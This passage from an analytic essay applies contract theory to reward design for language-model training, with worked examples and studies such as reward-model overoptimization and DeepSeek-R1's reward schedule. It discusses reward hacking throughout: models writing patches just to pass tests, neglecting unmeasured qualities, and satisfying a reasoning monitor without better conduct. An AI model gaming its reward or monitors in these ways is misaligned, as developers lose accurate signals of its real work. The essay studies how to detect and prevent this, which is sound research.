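Signals can also fail when the job has several parts and the contract measures only some of them. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) illustrate this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill the basic skills the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression.

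In the model, the agent divides effort between several tasks, and the cost of one task can depend on how much he does of another. Suppose the principal measures basic skills perfectly and cannot measure higher-order skills at all. The best payment per unit of basic skills is then

$$\alpha \;=\; B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of one more unit of basic and higher-order skills. $C_{12}$ is the rate at which work on one task raises the marginal cost of work on the other, and $C_{22}$ is the rate at which work on higher-order skills raises its own marginal cost.

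If both skills are worth 1 per unit, with $C_{22} = 1$ and $C_{12} = 0.5$, the best rate is 0.5, half of what basic skills are worth. If higher-order skills are worth 3 instead, the best rate is −0.5, and the school should penalize success in basic skills even though it values them. If work on one skill makes work on the other easier, so that $C_{12}$ is negative, the best rate exceeds 1. These results assume that teachers do some work on higher-order skills without being paid for it.

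In Holmström and Milgrom's example of a home renovation, the homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not his attention to detail, without which the job is worthless to her. The builder is willing to do some work without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides his time between speed and detail. Any bonus for finishing on time makes him give all his attention to speed, so the best linear contract is a fixed wage.

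This holds even if the builder is indifferent to risk, so the result is relevant to trained models. In Harris and Raviv's proof, the principal sells the job to the agent for a fixed fee. She cannot do this in Holmström and Milgrom's model, because it allows for a payoff that she cannot observe. Holmström concludes in his prize lecture that it may be best not to reward even a perfectly measured activity, and that an agent's firm control over a measure is sometimes a reason not to use it.

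A developer can do the equivalent of paying a fixed wage by leaving a measurable quality out of the reward and relying on what the starting model already does. This is more plausible for language models than for most machines, because they learn from human writing and so explain, document and qualify their work to some extent before any reinforcement learning. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) shows that a company may do best to appoint a manager biased towards the activity it measures less well. By analogy, a developer who expects the reward to make the model explain less could start from one that explains slightly too much.

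### The angle between measure and value

A simple model shows how much the principal loses when her measure and her goal differ. The agent chooses a vector of efforts $a$, with one entry per task. The principal values the result at $f \cdot a$, the performance measure equals $g \cdot a$, and effort costs the agent $|a|^2/2$. Zero effort on a task means the amount he would do unpaid, and negative effort means less than that.

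If the principal pays $s$ per unit of the measure, the agent chooses $a = sg$. The surplus, value minus cost, is $s\,f\cdot g - s^2|g|^2/2$. The best rate is $s = f\cdot g/|g|^2$, which gives

$$\frac{(f\cdot g)^2}{2|g|^2} \;=\; \tfrac12\,|f|^2\cos^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $f$ and $g$. The principal gets the full surplus, $|f|^2/2$, only if the two vectors point in the same direction. The squared cosine measures their congruence, the degree to which raising the measure takes the same work as raising the value.

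In *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, Budde (2006) traces this framework to Feltham and Xie (1994), who studied contracts with several measures, and the cosine to Baker (2000, 2002). Noise and risk aversion reduce the surplus by a separate factor, so a perfectly precise measure can still lead the agent to do the wrong work.

Suppose the two tasks are repairing a bug and documenting the repair, and the client values them equally, so $f = (1,1)$. A measure of repair alone, $(1,0)$, yields a surplus of 0.5 out of a possible 1. A second measure, $(1,-1)$, rises with repair and falls with documentation, as the share of code in a patch might. It is informative because the first measure carries no information about documentation. The table shows the effect of adding it to the first measure, which keeps a weight of 1.

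| Weight on the second measure | Combined measure | Best surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(2,-1)$ | 0.1 |
| 0 | $(1,0)$ | 0.5 |
| −0.25 | $(0.75,0.25)$ | 0.8 |
| −0.5 | $(0.5,0.5)$ | 1 |
| −1 | $(0,1)$ | 0.5 |

Giving the second measure equal weight loses four fifths of the surplus, even if the client chooses the best rate of pay. If she keeps the rate at 1, the surplus is −1.5. Weights in the ratio of 2 to −1 achieve the full surplus, and any positive weight on the second measure reduces it. This is consistent with Holmström's theorem, which is only that some use of an informative signal helps. Weights based on sensitivity and precision don't solve the problem either, because they are derived by assuming a single kind of effort.

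A developer can easily get the sign of the second measure's weight wrong. Suppose that in past attempts the amounts of repair and documentation were uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. The second measure then has a correlation of 0.6 with the true value, so a developer who looked only at this correlation would give the measure a positive weight. A regression of true value on both measures would give the right weights, 2 and −1, because $a_1 + a_2 = 2a_1 - (a_1 - a_2)$. The regression requires a sample of attempts whose true value she knows and in which both kinds of work vary.

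### Tasks that help or hinder each other

Budde points out that the cosine gives the right answer only if the tasks are independent and equally costly. In general, the direction of the work a measure produces matters more than the direction of the measure itself. Let $c$ be the effect of each task on the marginal cost of the other ($C_{12}$ in the teaching example). By Budde's general formula, the measure of repair alone then yields a share $(1-c)/2$ of the possible surplus when the rate of pay is set at its best value, $1-c$.

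| Repair and documentation | $c$ | Best rate of pay for repair | Share of possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help each other | −0.5 | 1.5 | 75% |
| Are independent | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Compete | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Compete strongly | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5% |

The measure and the client's values are the same in every row. To judge a reward component, a developer therefore needs to know both what it measures and whether training the model to do more of the measured work will lead it to do more or less of the other work.

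### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that every optimized AI system will neglect the qualities its evaluation doesn't cover. Their four axioms are that output quality has $N \geq 2$ dimensions, that the evaluation covers only $K < N$ of them, that the system responds to the evaluation, and that it has a fixed budget of effort to divide among the dimensions.

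They also assume that the system acts as if it gave each quality an effective weight. Let $w_i$ be the weight the principal puts on quality $i$ and $r_i$ its weight in the reward. The effective weight is $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$ for a measured quality and $(1-\lambda)w_i$ for an unmeasured one. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which evaluation drives behaviour in place of goals the system has absorbed. Dividing the effective weight by the true weight gives the distortion index:

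$$D_i \;=\; \begin{cases} \lambda\, r_i/w_i + 1 - \lambda & \text{if quality } i \text{ is measured},\\ 1-\lambda & \text{if it is not}.\end{cases}$$

Unmeasured qualities always have the lowest index. Because the budget is fixed and each quality has diminishing returns, the unmeasured ones receive less effort than the principal would choose, except where both amounts are zero. The principal therefore gets less than the best possible value. Suppose there are two equally valuable qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and the reward measures one of them at its true weight. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the system spends 80 per cent of its effort on the measured quality instead of the ideal 50 per cent, and the principal loses about 5 per cent of the best possible value.

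The main proposition follows from the assumptions, but much of the conclusion is already built into the effective weights, which favour measured qualities by construction. It also compares the system with an ideal one, so it doesn't imply that an unmeasured quality gets worse during training, which is what most experiments test.

### Where the further claims fail

To tell which qualities will receive too much or too little effort, a developer has to compare their indices with each other, not with 1. Wang and Huang also claim that, if all qualities have the same production function, a measured quality receives too much effort when its index is above 1 and too little when it is below 1. Both parts of this claim are wrong. In the example with two qualities, lowering the reward weight from 1 to 0.9 gives the measured quality an index of 0.95, yet it still receives too much effort, at 78 per cent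 of the total. In another example, three qualities are equally valuable and two are measured, with reward weights of 2 and 4. The first has an index of 1.5, but its share of effort falls from the ideal 33 per cent to 26, because the other measured quality has a larger reward weight.

For systems that use tools, Wang and Huang assume that a fixed share of all pairs of tools adds a new quality, such as whether one tool's output suits the next. The number of qualities then grows with the square of the number of tools. If half of all pairs matter and the evaluation covers two qualities per tool, it covers 62 per cent of the qualities with ten tools and 8 per cent with a hundred. They conclude from their main proposition that distortion grows as coverage shrinks, but this doesn't follow from it.

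It can go either way. The table gives the loss relative to the best possible value, assuming 100 equally valuable qualities, square-root returns and $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Qualities measured | Reward weight of 1 on each | Total reward weight of 100, split equally |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 80% |

Measuring one quality out of 100 diverts little effort from the other 99 if that quality has an ordinary weight in the reward. The loss becomes severe if the entire reward depends on it. More tools are therefore dangerous if the reward concentrates on a shrinking part of the work. That concentration is plausible but needs a separate argument.

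A single overall score for an attempt would give the developer all she needs if the judge weighed every quality correctly. In the repair example, the combined measure $(1,1)$ is a single number, yet it achieves the full surplus because it points in the right direction. Wang and Huang also reject single scores, saying that one dimension of feedback leaves nearly all of the quality space without control, but the example shows that this is mistaken. The difficulty is that judges overlook some qualities and misjudge others.

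### Does a model have a fixed budget?

Under the budget assumption, a gain in one quality always reduces another. A strict token limit has this effect in some tasks, but without one, the model can write more. Singhal and colleagues saw the average length of answers more than double during training. A response can also improve in two qualities at once, for instance when a simpler fix is both more reliable and easier to read.

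The usual training objective has a different constraint, which is that the probabilities of all responses sum to one. Making some responses more likely makes others less likely, and an unmeasured quality rises or falls with the responses that have it. Let $v$ be that quality and $h$ a new reward component with a small weight $\delta$. Differentiating the exponential formula for the best policy gives

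$$\text{change in the average of } v \;\approx\; \frac{\delta}{\beta}\,\operatorname{Cov}(v,h),$$

where the covariance is taken over the policy's responses to one prompt before the change.

For example, suppose half of a model's fixes come with a clear explanation, and the developer adds a bonus of 0.2 for short patches. If 30 per cent of explained fixes and 70 per cent of unexplained ones are short, the covariance between being explained and being short is −0.1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula gives a fall in the share of explained fixes from 50 to 46 per cent, which matches the exact answer to the nearest per cent. A bonus of 1 would lower the share to 35 per cent. If the 30 and 70 per cent were reversed, the bonus of 0.2 would raise the share to 54 per cent, although the reward would still ignore explanations.

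A developer can estimate this covariance before training by having experts grade the neglected quality in a sample of the model's attempts. The estimate is only a first approximation, because training also changes responses outside the sample and the covariance changes as the policy does.

### Evidence on neglected qualities

Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they propose giving the same model larger sets of tools to see whether unmeasured qualities suffer more. They also suggest estimating $\lambda$ by comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation. That comparison could badly underestimate a reward's influence, because a model may keep a rewarded habit when nobody is grading. The estimate of $\lambda$ would then be near zero even if the reward had produced the habit.

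The length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues is good evidence that adding a component to a reward can damage something the component doesn't measure, such as factual accuracy in their experiment. The result fits the idea of competing tasks, since a shorter answer has less room for detail.

The medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports the idea behind the distortion index, because the researchers could tell the direction of the damage before training. They had edited answers and found what the reward favoured.

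The same experiment is harder to reconcile with a theory that counts measured dimensions. Grouping the checklist criteria recovered part of the lost appropriateness without measuring anything new. In writing tasks, appropriateness improved even under the plain weighted sum, although the checklist did not measure it. Such a gain would be surprising under a fixed budget, but the covariance formula allows it whenever answers that meet the checklist also tend to be more appropriate.

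The study of code quality and GRPO found no sign of a trade-off between correctness and quality. However, its reward covered both, so the study provides little evidence about what happens to work that a reward leaves out.

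## Signals the model can raise without doing better work

Holmström's agent chooses only how hard to work, and that choice sets the probability of every signal. Under that assumption, a programmer can win more approvals only by taking more care, which also makes his code pass more tests. A trained model has more freedom, because training can make one kind of patch more common without changing the others, even if that patch wins approval for a bad reason. Recent work in contract theory on agents with this freedom gives a different rule for choosing signals.

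### An agent who sets the odds of every result

In *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2024) let the agent choose any probability distribution $\mu$ over a range of outputs. The cost to the agent varies smoothly with the distribution and is higher for distributions that make higher output more likely. Pay cannot fall below zero.

With only two outputs, success and failure, the agent chooses a probability of success $p$ at a cost $c(p)$. If $m$ is his utility from the pay for a failure, he picks $p^*$ when

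$$u(w(1)) \;=\; c'(p^*) + m.$$

Suppose the agent's utility from a payment $w$ is $2\sqrt{w}$ and his cost of succeeding with probability $p$ is $2p^2$. To get a success rate of 80 per cent, the principal must make success worth 3.2 units of utility more than failure, so she pays 2.56 for a success and nothing for a failure.

The general condition has the same form. For every output $x$ that can occur under the chosen distribution,

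$$u(w(x)) \;=\; c_\mu(x) + m,$$

where $c_\mu(x)$ is the marginal cost of moving a little probability from the lowest output to $x$. The contract reimburses the agent for that cost and does nothing else. In slides on the paper, Georgiadis and colleagues put this beside the standard condition for two levels of effort, in which pay depends on the likelihood ratio. The ratio is missing from the new condition.

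The strength of the evidence drops out of the contract because a flexible agent gives the principal more constraints to satisfy. Holmström's principal faces one incentive constraint, an average over all outputs. Many pay rules satisfy it, and she picks the cheapest, which puts bonuses and penalties where the evidence of effort is strongest. A flexible agent can shift probability between any two outputs, so the principal faces a separate constraint for each output. Together these constraints fix the contract up to the constant $m$, and the lower limit on pay fixes $m$, which leaves her no choice of pay rule.

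In Stole's example, the best contract pays less for middle output than for low output, because middle output is stronger evidence of low effort. An agent who could throw away part of his output would turn every middle result into a low one. Georgiadis and colleagues prove that if better distributions of output are harder for the agent to produce, pay can never fall as output rises across the outputs that actually occur.

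They also say that real agents may have only limited flexibility, and that their tools do not apply to most versions of Holmström's model. The pay condition needs only local flexibility, meaning the agent can make any small change to the distribution he has chosen. A language model probably lies between the two theories. The exponential formula assumes that the probability of each response can be adjusted separately. In a real network, the same parameters produce every response, so making one response more likely also makes similar responses more likely.

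### Paying for the estimated outcome

Bonham and Riggs-Cragun (2021), in *Contracting on Aggregated Accounting Estimates*, also let the agent choose any distribution. Without incentives he would produce a distribution $g$, and choosing another distribution $f$ costs him the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $f$ from $g$. His best response to a pay rule $s$ is then proportional to $g(x)\,e^{U(s(x))}$, where $U$ is his utility from money. This is the formula for a trained policy with $\beta = 1$.

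Suppose the principal can observe the results $x$ that she cares about and values them at $B(x)$. The best contract satisfies

$$\frac{1}{U'(s(x))} \;=\; \text{constant} + B(x) - s(x),$$

so pay depends on the results only through their value to her. If the agent is indifferent to risk, he receives the whole value less a fixed amount. When she values several results linearly, their weights in the contract are simply her own weights. Banker and Datar would have her put less weight on revenue than on expenses if revenue is noisier. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun would have her pay on revenue minus expenses, however noisy either is.

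The evidence from executive pay doesn't settle which theory is right. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun cite a study by Core, Guay and Verrecchia in which noisier measures got less weight in chief executives' cash pay, as Banker and Datar predict, but more weight in their total pay.

Usually the principal cannot observe what she values and has only some evidence $y$. The best pay then depends on $\mathbb{E}[B(x) \mid y]$, her estimate of the value given all the evidence, so a measure is useful only if it improves that estimate. If she can already observe the outcome she values, further measures are useless, however much they reveal about the agent's effort. In Holmström's model, by contrast, a principal who sees exactly what she values can still gain from a reviewer's verdict.

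Their model of window dressing, which means raising the evidence without raising performance, shows how the estimate works. True performance $x$ and the evidence $y$ each start with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $\rho$. A principal who values each unit of $x$ at 1 should pay $\rho y$ less a constant.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Rise in average evidence | Rise in average performance | Window dressing |
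|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent manipulates the evidence at every correlation between 0 and 1, yet the estimate $\rho y$ stays right on average. Manipulation is greatest at a correlation of 0.5. At lower correlations the evidence is easier to manipulate, but the reward for it is too small for the agent to gain much by doing so.

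The estimate remains right because pay that depends only on $y$ gives the agent no reason to change the odds of $x$ for a given $y$. A score of 2 therefore means the same thing after the contract as it did before. How far the result carries over to training depends on this property.

### The reward that produces a given policy

The same reasoning works for a training reward when a prompt has a finite number of possible outputs. The usual training objective is then

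$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The probabilities must sum to one, so let $\nu$ be the multiplier on that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \beta - \nu \;=\; 0.$$

The objective is strictly concave, so this condition identifies its only maximum. A developer who wants the policy $\pi^*$ therefore has to use the reward

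$$r(y) \;=\; \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

This is Georgiadis and colleagues' pay condition for a risk-neutral agent, with $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the marginal cost. It applies to any target that gives nonzero probability to every output the starting model can produce.

Suppose a model can write only three patches for a bug: a careful one, a careless one and one written just to pass the tests. Their probabilities are 30, 50 and 20 per cent, the developer wants 80, 15 and 5 per cent, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Under the formula, training produces that policy only if, compared with the careless patch, the careful patch gets an average reward 1.09 higher and the test-written patch gets one 0.09 lower.

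If a signal $z$ has probability $q(z \mid y)$ after output $y$ and earns a reward $R(z)$, the objective depends on the reward only through its mean, $r(y) = \sum_z q(z \mid y)R(z)$. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (Xia, 2025) builds a general theory on the equivalent fact about contracts, that a noisy measure affects an agent's choice only through his expected utility in each state of the world. If the agent is risk-neutral and the principal can pay or charge him any amount, one measure is at least as good as another in every such problem exactly when it can generate every set of average payments across states that the other can.

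Suppose the tests are flaky and pass the three patches 80, 40 and 80 per cent of the time. Any reward based on the tests alone gives the careful and test-written patches the same average, so it cannot produce the target policy. If a reviewer also approves the patches 70, 50 and 20 per cent of the time, a reward of 1.55 for passing the tests plus 2.37 for an approval produces the target exactly. These weights come from the policy the developer wants, and the precision of the two signals does not affect them.

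Noise still affects how many attempts training needs. In one of Xia's examples, a firm cannot see whether a project turned out "left" or "right" and compares three measures of the outcome. The first is correct 70 per cent of the time. The second gives no information half the time and is otherwise correct 80 per cent of the time. The third is equally likely to give a strong signal, which is correct 80 per cent of the time, or a weak one, which is correct 60 per cent of the time. With any of the three, the firm can set the average reward for each outcome at any level. But if the two averages must differ by 1, the smallest possible variance in the reward is 1.31 with the first measure, 1.14 with the second and 1.00 with the third. Training with the third would need about a quarter fewer attempts than training with the first.

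Suppose the developer values an output at $V(y)$ and counts the penalty for moving away from the starting model as a real loss. Her best reward is then $V(y)$. If she can observe only signals $z$, which are fixed for each output, a reward based on them does not change the relative odds of outputs with the same signals. The average value of those outputs therefore stays the same, and her best reward is $\mathbb{E}[V \mid z]$, as in Bonham and Riggs-Cragun's model.

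This suggests that a signal belongs in the training reward if it improves estimates of the value of the outputs that the trained policy will produce. None of these papers states this criterion, which is an inference from their results. The focus on the trained policy's outputs goes beyond the exact formula, under which the starting model's outputs would be enough to learn what each signal means. Real training can change that meaning, because a network learns kinds of behaviour as well as separate outputs.

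For example, suppose again that 30 per cent of a model's passing patches are careful fixes, 50 per cent are careless and 20 per cent are written just to pass the tests. Training then eliminates the careless fixes, leaving 60 per cent careful and 40 per cent written just to pass the tests. The table shows the share of careful fixes among passing patches, using the earlier figures for the format check and the reviewer.

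| Further signal | Careful, before training | Careful, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Format check passes | 46% | 60% |
| Format check fails | 12% | 60% |
| Reviewer approves | 56% | 84% |
| Reviewer rejects | 24% | 36% |

Before training, the format check seems to identify bad patches better than the reviewer does. After training, it adds no information, and the reviewer's verdict becomes more useful. A developer who chose between the two signals by studying the starting model's outputs might well have wrongly kept the format check.

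### Giving manipulable data less weight

Manipulation can also weaken a signal gradually, the more so the more weight it carries. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this in settings such as web search. A search engine wants to rank a site by its relevance $\eta$, but it sees only the site's contents, summarized as

$$x \;=\; \eta + m\beta\gamma.$$

In this model the engine assigns the score $\beta x + \beta_0$, where $\beta$ is the weight on $x$, and its objective is to make the score as close to $\eta$ as possible. The owner's skill at gaming the ranking is $\gamma$, and $m$ is how strongly owners respond in general.

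The engine loses information because some owners are better at gaming the ranking than others, so a high $x$ may reflect relevance or skill at gaming. Raising $\beta$ makes the two harder to tell apart. If every owner gamed the ranking equally, the engine could subtract the same amount from every site's $x$.

Suppose $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are uncorrelated with variances of 1, and $m = 1$. With the best constant $\beta_0$, the average squared error is

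$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4.$$

The first term comes from giving relevance too little weight and the second from gaming. A regression of relevance on the observed data would give a coefficient of $1/(1+\beta^2)$.

| Policy | Weight used | Weight a regression then suggests | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Use the weight that was right before gaming | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
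| Re-estimate until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| Minimize the error | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.289 |

An engine that ignores gaming does no better than one that ignores the data. Re-estimating the weight as owners adapt removes most of the error, but a still lower weight does better. Re-estimation settles at 0.68, the most accurate weight for the data owners produce in response to it. A small cut from there loses almost no accuracy on that data, and the reduction in gaming more than makes up for the loss. Frankel and Kartik prove that, with linear rules, the best weight is always below the one that re-estimation settles on.

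The best policy needs commitment, because once the engine uses 0.59, an analyst who looks only at the engine's own data will recommend changing to 0.74, which would make the ranking worse.

Ball (2025), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, finds that with several features, the most accurate score underweights some to deter distortion and overweights others so that the score is correct on average. He assumes that an intermediary computes the score and passes only that to the decision maker. The decision maker prefers this to seeing every feature, because if he saw them all, he would be tempted to use the manipulable ones fully.

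A developer re-estimates in this way when she repeatedly collects ratings of the current model's answers and refits her reward model. The analogy suggests giving an easily manipulated part of the reward somewhat less weight than the latest fit implies. But Frankel and Kartik's designer wants to measure a quality that her rule cannot change, while a developer wants the reward to improve the quality. A lower weight also weakens the incentive for that improvement.

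*Executive Compensation with Environmental and Social Performance* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2025) studies pay contracts when managers can game measures of their company's social performance. If the board wants more social investment than the level that maximizes the share price, the best contract still uses these measures, but it makes pay less sensitive to them than it would if they couldn't be gamed. Having several independent measures reduces the harm from gaming, so Chaigneau and Sahuguet warn that efforts to harmonize the measures may backfire. By the same logic, several judge models with different weaknesses should be harder to exploit than several copies of one judge, even if the copied judge is more accurate than each of the others.

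The principal in Bonham and Riggs-Cragun's model also discounts the evidence, paying $\rho y$ instead of $y$, where $\rho$ is the regression coefficient. She has no reason to discount it further, because incentives in the model do not change what the evidence means. Whether a developer should discount a signal further depends on whether training on it weakens its relation to real quality.

### When the score rises and quality falls

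Gao, Schulman and Hilton examined this question for learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As they optimized against the proxies, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

They found that simple formulas fitted the gold score well. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ as fitted constants, the gain from reinforcement learning was about

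$$d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The gain in gold score peaks at 37 per cent of the distance at which it disappears entirely. With larger proxies, the decline began at a greater distance. In the experiments, a divergence penalty acted much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance.

A reward model can fail even if it was accurate on the data used to test it. Suppose the starting model's scores are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Under the exact formula, training on the score moves the average to $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.25$ the average becomes 4, a score that only about 3 in 100,000 of the starting model's answers exceeded, so the developer had almost no examples from which to learn what such a score means.

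Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, repeated the experiment with newer models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had between 70 million and 1.4 billion, and a reward model with 7 billion served as the gold standard. Late in training with a standard proxy, the proxy score rose while the gold score fell. Reversing a quarter of the preference labels made the problem notably worse. Random errors in a direct check tend mainly to slow learning, but errors in the labels of a learned reward model probably do more damage because they become fixed errors in the fitted model, which the policy can exploit consistently.

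Miao and colleagues address this by making the reward model compress each answer into a summary that predicts the human preference and keeps as little other information as possible. With this reward model, both scores kept rising in the simulation. On a set of real requests for help, GPT-4 preferred answers from the model trained this way in 54.5 per cent of cases, and answers from a model trained with a standard reward model in 12 per cent. When the standard reward model was combined with a divergence penalty, the figures were 49 and 19.5 per cent.

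The method removes information that is irrelevant to preferences in the training data. Length usually does predict preferences in that data, but stops predicting quality once the policy exploits it. The method has no obvious way to remove a feature like this.

A weighted checklist can have the same problem as a model fitted to preferences. In the 2026 medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which used such a checklist, the score on checklist-style criteria rose while the score on physicians' criteria fell. Lamparth and colleagues' proof, from the same year, is a reason not to rely on tests with a fixed set of answers to predict such failures.

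### Which signals trained DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1 is unusually specific about when the company added each signal to the reward. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from a base model without showing it worked examples. The reward gave equal weight to whether the final answer was correct and whether the response kept its reasoning separate from its answer in the required format. A program compared mathematical answers with known ones and ran code against tests. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

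DeepSeek did not use learned reward models at this stage, either for outcomes or for steps. It explained that a policy tends to exploit such models during large-scale training, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. To train R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, then used two stages of reinforcement learning. Between those stages, it fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, about 600,000 of which involved reasoning.

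| Stage | Signals in the reward |
|---|---|
| R1-Zero, 10,400 steps | Correctness and format |
| R1, first stage | Rule-based checks, plus the share of the reasoning written in the target language |
| R1, second stage, first 1,300 steps | Rule-based checks and language consistency |
| R1, second stage, last 400 steps | The same, plus learned models of helpfulness and safety for general requests |

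General requests have no answer key, so DeepSeek trained one model to judge helpfulness and another to judge safety. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, chosen so that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the reasoning as well.

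DeepSeek used these reward models only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer training on them led to reward hacking. In one reported run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contest problems from Codeforces.

The schedule fits the criterion fairly well. Comparison with a known answer is nearly as reliable after 10,000 steps as at the start, whereas a preference model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers used to fit that model. Adding the preference models late also lets them score answers close to those the finished model will give. But the choice of 400 looks like a practical judgment, and another developer with a better preference model might be able to train on it for longer. The language reward needs a separate justification because it serves readability rather than correctness.

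### Keeping a signal out of the reward

DeepSeek could see that the helpfulness reward had gone wrong because Codeforces scores were not part of that reward. The physicians' criteria in the medical experiment and the gold model in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's work were also kept out of the reward, and they revealed similar failures. A developer who puts every signal she has into the reward may have none left to reveal such a failure.

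Holmström's theorem gives no reason to leave an informative signal out of the contract, because the principal in his model knows how the agent will respond and never needs to check. A developer doesn't know which policy a reward will produce, and holding a signal out of the reward to check the model is useful only because of that uncertainty.

How much harm it does to leave a signal out of the reward depends on what the other signals cover. In the bug-repair example with only careful and careless fixes, if the reviewer is left out, the developer needs about 38 per cent more attempts to detect the same difference in quality. That may be acceptable in exchange for an independent check. But if the model can also write code just to pass the tests, and only the reviewer recognises it, the model will not learn to choose careful fixes, however many attempts it makes. The developer can then use the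 held-out reviews only to detect the failure.

Expensive judgments are often better suited to checking a model than to training it. Suppose experts find 60 per cent of patches careful before a training run, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 55 per cent. With about 780 expert reviews before the run and 780 after it, that fall would equal two standard errors. The training run may involve hundreds of thousands of attempts, and 1,560 reviews spread among them would add little to the reward.

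A check on whether the model is doing better work has to come from a source whose mistakes differ from those in the reward, such as a physician where the reward uses a checklist, or tests the model never sees where the reward uses a reviewer. Holding out tasks but keeping the same reviewer is not enough. If her verdicts on half the tasks are in the reward, her verdicts on the other half can show whether the model has learned to please her in general, but not whether pleasing her still means doing good work, because she has the same blind spots on both halves. Similarly, rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor of its reasoning can improve the monitor's verdict without improving the model's conduct.

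A held-out signal also becomes less reliable if the developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose she trains 16 versions of equal quality and keeps the one with the highest held-out score. If the errors in the scores are independent and normal, the winner's score will be too high by about 1.8 standard errors on average. An index that Miao and colleagues propose for detecting over-optimization carries a related risk. It measures how far a model's answers have moved into unusual regions of the reward model's internal summary, and they suggest using it to adjust settings and decide when to stop training. Each such decision favours models that look normal by the index, whether or not their answers are good. This selection pressure is far weaker than that of thousands of reward updates, but after many rounds the developer needs a fresh check.
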